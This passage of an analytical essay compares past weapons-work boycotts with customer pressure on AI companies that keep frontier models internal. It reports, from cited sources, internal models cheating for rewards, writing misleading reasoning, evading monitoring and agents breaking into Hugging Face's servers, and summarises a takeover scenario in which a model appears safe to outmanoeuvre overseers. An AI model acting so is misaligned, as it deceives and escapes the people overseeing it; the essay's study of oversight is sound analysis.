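GE did stay out of nuclear weapons. GE's *Military Products* (2020) states that the company makes no nuclear weapons or parts for them, and makes similar statements about cluster bombs and land mines, though GE still sells other military equipment. If GE had left purely because of the market in 1992, it would have less reason to disavow these weapons almost thirty years later. The statement suggests that GE cares about its reputation on this subject, though the boycott is only one possible reason.

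### Safer, or only somewhere else

The sale transferred GE's weapons work to new owners, but there is no sign that it made the work safer or reduced the number of American warheads. *General Electric on parole* (Burch, 1993) reports that the deal also gave GE two seats on Martin Marietta's board, so GE kept some influence over the buyer.

Martin Marietta sold almost nothing to households, so a boycott of its products would have been pointless. INFACT's success, if it was one, therefore removed shoppers' leverage over this work. The same thing happened with napalm. *Napalm*, a Times Higher Education review of Robert Neer's history of the weapon, notes that other companies took Dow's place.

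A transfer can still do some good. The seller's employees no longer have to take part in work they object to, and if fewer companies are willing to do it, those that remain may charge more. A transfer could also make things worse if the new owner has less experience or weaker safeguards. There is no evidence from Rocky Flats that a consumer brand made much difference. Dow, which sold Saran Wrap, let drums leak for years, and Rockwell, which had few consumer products, committed environmental crimes at the same plant. Both companies worked for the same customer under the same kind of indemnity, which probably mattered more than what else they sold.

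### How far the comparison with AI goes

Rocky Flats most closely resembles an AI company's work for a military or intelligence agency on a classified network. Subscribers cannot see accidents there, and the agency may care more about getting a capable model quickly than about how carefully the company handles it. An AI company could also do what GE did and move controversial work to a subsidiary or contractor that has no subscribers to lose.

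But GE could sell its aerospace business and go on making the same light bulbs. An AI company uses its internal models to write code and develop its next product, so it cannot easily sell them and carry on as before. Customers who object to how the company treats those models can therefore often keep pressuring it for as long as it sells AI.

Unlike Dow's and GE's customers, AI customers also have a selfish reason to react, because an internal model may behave much like the one they are about to buy. AI companies may therefore have more to fear from a boycott than the weak effect of the older ones suggests.

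AI companies have no general indemnity like the one at Rocky Flats, so lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI still put some pressure on them. If a government promised to cover an AI company's losses in return for secret work, the promise would weaken that pressure on the work customers have the least influence over.

Outsiders may find it harder to investigate an AI company than a plutonium plant. Martell only had to test soil from public land, where plutonium remains for thousands of years. Hugging Face was able to investigate in 2026 because OpenAI's agents had left traces on its servers. When an accident stays inside a company's own network, the evidence lasts only as long as the company keeps its logs.

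## The proposal to keep the strongest models in-house

If a company never sells its best model, customers may not learn that it exists. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

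Part of the difficulty comes from how the companies train and monitor their models. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. The most advanced internal models are also harder to monitor because they write down less of their reasoning, and some have written misleading versions of it. Some insiders told Mills these problems are fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

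Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because its responsibility starts in training and includes how its own staff use a model. It added that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

### What each option does to customer pressure

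*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarised the options under discussion: the companies could keep future frontier models for internal use only, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models.

Keeping a model internal removes the release date, which OpenAI's executives cited when staff asked for better monitoring. But a planned release also brings safety tests, a system card and many more people who might notice a fault. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, staff who have 10,000 conversations a day between them would wait 100 days, on average, to see it. A million customers who each have one conversation a day would see it about once a day, though they might not recognise or report it. A company could still run the same tests on an internal model and publish the results, but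 customers would not be waiting for the results, and California requires a public report only on models that a company offers to outsiders.

Narrower products would leave customers with some influence. Mills mentioned business work, science and mathematics as possible fields for them. A drug company, for example, might send in a research problem and receive an answer without using the model directly. It could complain about bad answers or cancel its contract, and the AI company would still have launch dates to meet. But the drug company couldn't see for itself how the model behaves when editing the AI company's own code. If it learned of an accident during that work, it would have a selfish reason to react, because the same model would be working on its research problems.

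Stopping training would make a company more dependent on its customers, because it would have only its existing models to sell. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, so if it stopped alone, customers would probably soon take their business to rivals, in effect punishing it for stopping. An agreement among the leading companies to stop together would reduce this problem, but they would still need to guard the powerful models they had already trained.

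### The argument for releasing sooner

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay published by the AI Futures Project in about June 2026, argues against withholding models. Its concern is that an AI system could seize power, either for its own goals or on behalf of a small group of people. The danger could begin when a company uses a model internally to automate AI research. If that model has the wrong goals, it could build a more capable successor that shares them. A safety test before the successor's public release would then come too late, because the successor might be able to appear safe or outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop its release.

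Delaying releases also widens the gap between the models a company has and the models everyone else knows about. The author argues that public access spreads powerful AI among more people, gives outside researchers better models to study, and shows society what AI can do while there is still time to respond. Access for a few chosen partners brings only some of these benefits. The author tentatively recommends that companies not delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use. If a model can nearly or fully automate AI research, the author would prefer that the company release it before using it for that research, which is the reverse of what companies do now.

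In this argument, the public matters more as an observer than as a source of income. But the public can't see every important risk. For example, a company could release a model on the day it finished training and still give it poorly monitored access to company systems.

### The argument for withholding

Misuse is the clearest reason to withhold a model, and it was Anthropic's main reason for restricting Mythos Preview. The AI Futures author accepts that delaying a release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but is unsure about the medium term and suspects that delays do harm in the long term, because society would be less prepared when a much more capable model came out. The author also concedes that for some years the best protection might be to keep the public well behind the frontier, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. This would take discipline and lose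 the lab many sales.

A released model also helps rivals, who can use it for their own research or train their models on its answers. The author considers this possibly the biggest drawback of release, since it speeds up the whole industry. Withholding a model stops outsiders from copying its abilities through its answers, but does less to stop thieves from taking the weights. A company that isn't serving the model to customers may keep copies on fewer machines. However, a model that nobody can buy is also a more tempting target, and limited access did not keep unauthorised people out of Claude Mythos.

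Some staff argue more simply that a company should not give the public a model it cannot control. But the same argument applies to letting the model write the company's code. Keeping the model in-house therefore protects people well against misuse by outsiders, but poorly against a model that misbehaves on its own.

### Why a company might prefer not to sell

A company may also keep a model to itself for commercial reasons. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted that companies would use a growing number of their best models only internally. AI researchers are scarce and expensive. A company whose models could do their work might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and its income from selling access might look small by comparison. If the first company to build human-level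 AI could capture most of the market, it would also gain by keeping its best model from competitors.

Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little public evidence. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee had said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. In both cases the companies delayed sales but did not give them up. Anthropic's revenue has since grown so quickly that withholding a model would now cost it far more.

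Stix and colleagues also argued in the Apollo report that companies have good reasons to make a model safe before release, because this improves their reputation and gives customers a more useful product, but that these reasons are weaker for internal use. Safeguards also tend to make a model less capable, so staff may want weaker ones on the models they use themselves. OpenAI's unmonitored tests in July 2026 are partly consistent with this.

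### How an unsold model earns money

A lab can earn money from a model it doesn't sell by using it to speed up research on the next one. In Anthropic's plan for "closing the loop", agents would eventually build and train new models themselves. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Research may have sped up much less, since more code does not necessarily mean better models.

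Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for faster research, which the company reaches if AI helps to double the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces this threshold through successive versions of the company's prospectus. In early November, Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not its observations of current ones. It did not specify which future models it meant or how much it expected them to speed up its research.

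A hidden model can also power the narrower products that staff have discussed, or produce training data for a smaller model that the company sells. In both cases, customers pay for the hidden model's work but cannot examine the model itself.

Impressive results may also attract investors. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Mathematicians can check a proof without using the model that found it, so a company can demonstrate a model's ability without releasing it. But a proof gives outsiders no evidence about whether the model obeys its operators.

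### When computing power is worth more in research

Customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Suppose that a company uses 60 units of computing power to serve customers, and that each unit earns s a year. The company's most promising research already has the chips it needs, and an extra unit spent on further experiments would be worth m a year in better future products. If a share r of the customers leave after an accident, the company can move the chips they were using into research. Its annual loss is then

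60 × r × (s − m)

In this invented example, s is $1 billion, m is $200 million, and an accident drives away 10% of customers. The company loses $6 billion in sales but recovers $1.2 billion by using the six spare units for research, so its net loss is $4.8 billion. If a new model then makes research so productive that m rises to $900 million, the company depends much less on its customers, though it has as many as before, and the same accident costs it only $600 million. A safeguard that cuts the chance of the accident by five percentage points was worth $240 million a year to the company before the new model and is worth $30 million a year after it.

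If m rises above s, the company would gain by taking chips away from customers even without an accident, and it would lose nothing if those customers left.

Withholding a model could remove most of the restraint that customers provide while leaving much of the pressure to hurry. If the new model adds $20 billion a year to the value of the company's research, each week that staff wait for a safety review costs the company about $385 million, whether or not it ever sells the model. The deadline for the review becomes the first day of internal use instead of the day of release.

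Customers would still matter for two reasons that the example leaves out. First, research is valuable partly because the company expects to sell something later, so an accident that permanently damaged its reputation would lower m as well as s. Second, the company has to pay for its chips while the research continues. Anthropic's prospectus shows that revenue more than covered its computing and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026, which were about $7.8 billion, or 48% of revenue. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised, but its cash would cover only about a sixth of its computing commitments. If Anthropic stopped selling, it would need much more from investors. Keeping the best model for research while selling an older one seems more realistic, and the company would then depend on customers who know nothing about its most dangerous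 work.

### Staff, evaluators, insurers and shareholders

Staff are best placed to replace the pressure from customers, because they know which models exist and how the company uses them. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reported that a small group of elite researchers had repeatedly clashed with their companies over strategy, and that any agreement the companies made with the government or one another would also have to satisfy these researchers. They are hard to replace, so companies take their threats to resign seriously.

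Automating research could weaken that threat, however. A company that needs fewer researchers loses less when one resigns, just as a company that earns less from sales loses less when a customer leaves. Employees could therefore lose their influence at about the same time as customers do. Employees may also understand less of what is happening. Anthropic warned investors that as Claude speeds up the company's work, the company might lose sight of some processes, and that people could find these hard to understand and control.

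Outside evaluators who work inside a company could see some of what staff see without depending on the company for their careers. METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated how much research had accelerated. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the threshold in Anthropic's policy, which is a doubling. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

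METR's review gave the public a correction that no customer could have made. But Anthropic redacted information that could help other developers move faster, which prevented METR from sharing the company's forecasts for future models. Anthropic later relied on its expectations of those models when it announced that it had met the threshold. Evaluators also have little power of their own if a company ignores them, and the company can end their access if it is voluntary.

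Stix and colleagues proposed a more formal arrangement, in which a company would write a system card before deploying a model internally and share it with cleared staff and government agencies. One internal team would monitor how staff used the model, and an oversight board would supervise decisions about internal deployment. This would keep some of the discipline of a release even though the model isn't sold, but the board would need the power to stop a deployment that executives wanted.

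Insurers could charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them, as long as the companies expected to be held responsible for the damage. The AI Futures essay warned that making AI companies liable for serious harm would delay public releases without affecting internal use, because internal use does no direct harm. The break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks later weakened the assumption that internal use is harmless. An insurer could reasonably require better sandboxes and live monitoring before covering losses from such break-ins. No insurer is publicly known to have done so, and Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

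Shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic because the founders hold most of the votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its strategic business partners hold mostly non-voting shares. Employees other than the founders receive a class of shares that carries votes on a few matters. Shareholders may also want the company to use its strongest models as much as possible, since they profit if research speeds up.

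Securities law has nonetheless led to disclosures about internal research. Zinner found the announcement about the research threshold in an amended prospectus, but none in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic first told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later added that this had already happened. Customers could read these admissions only because Anthropic was selling shares to the public, which OpenAI has not yet done.
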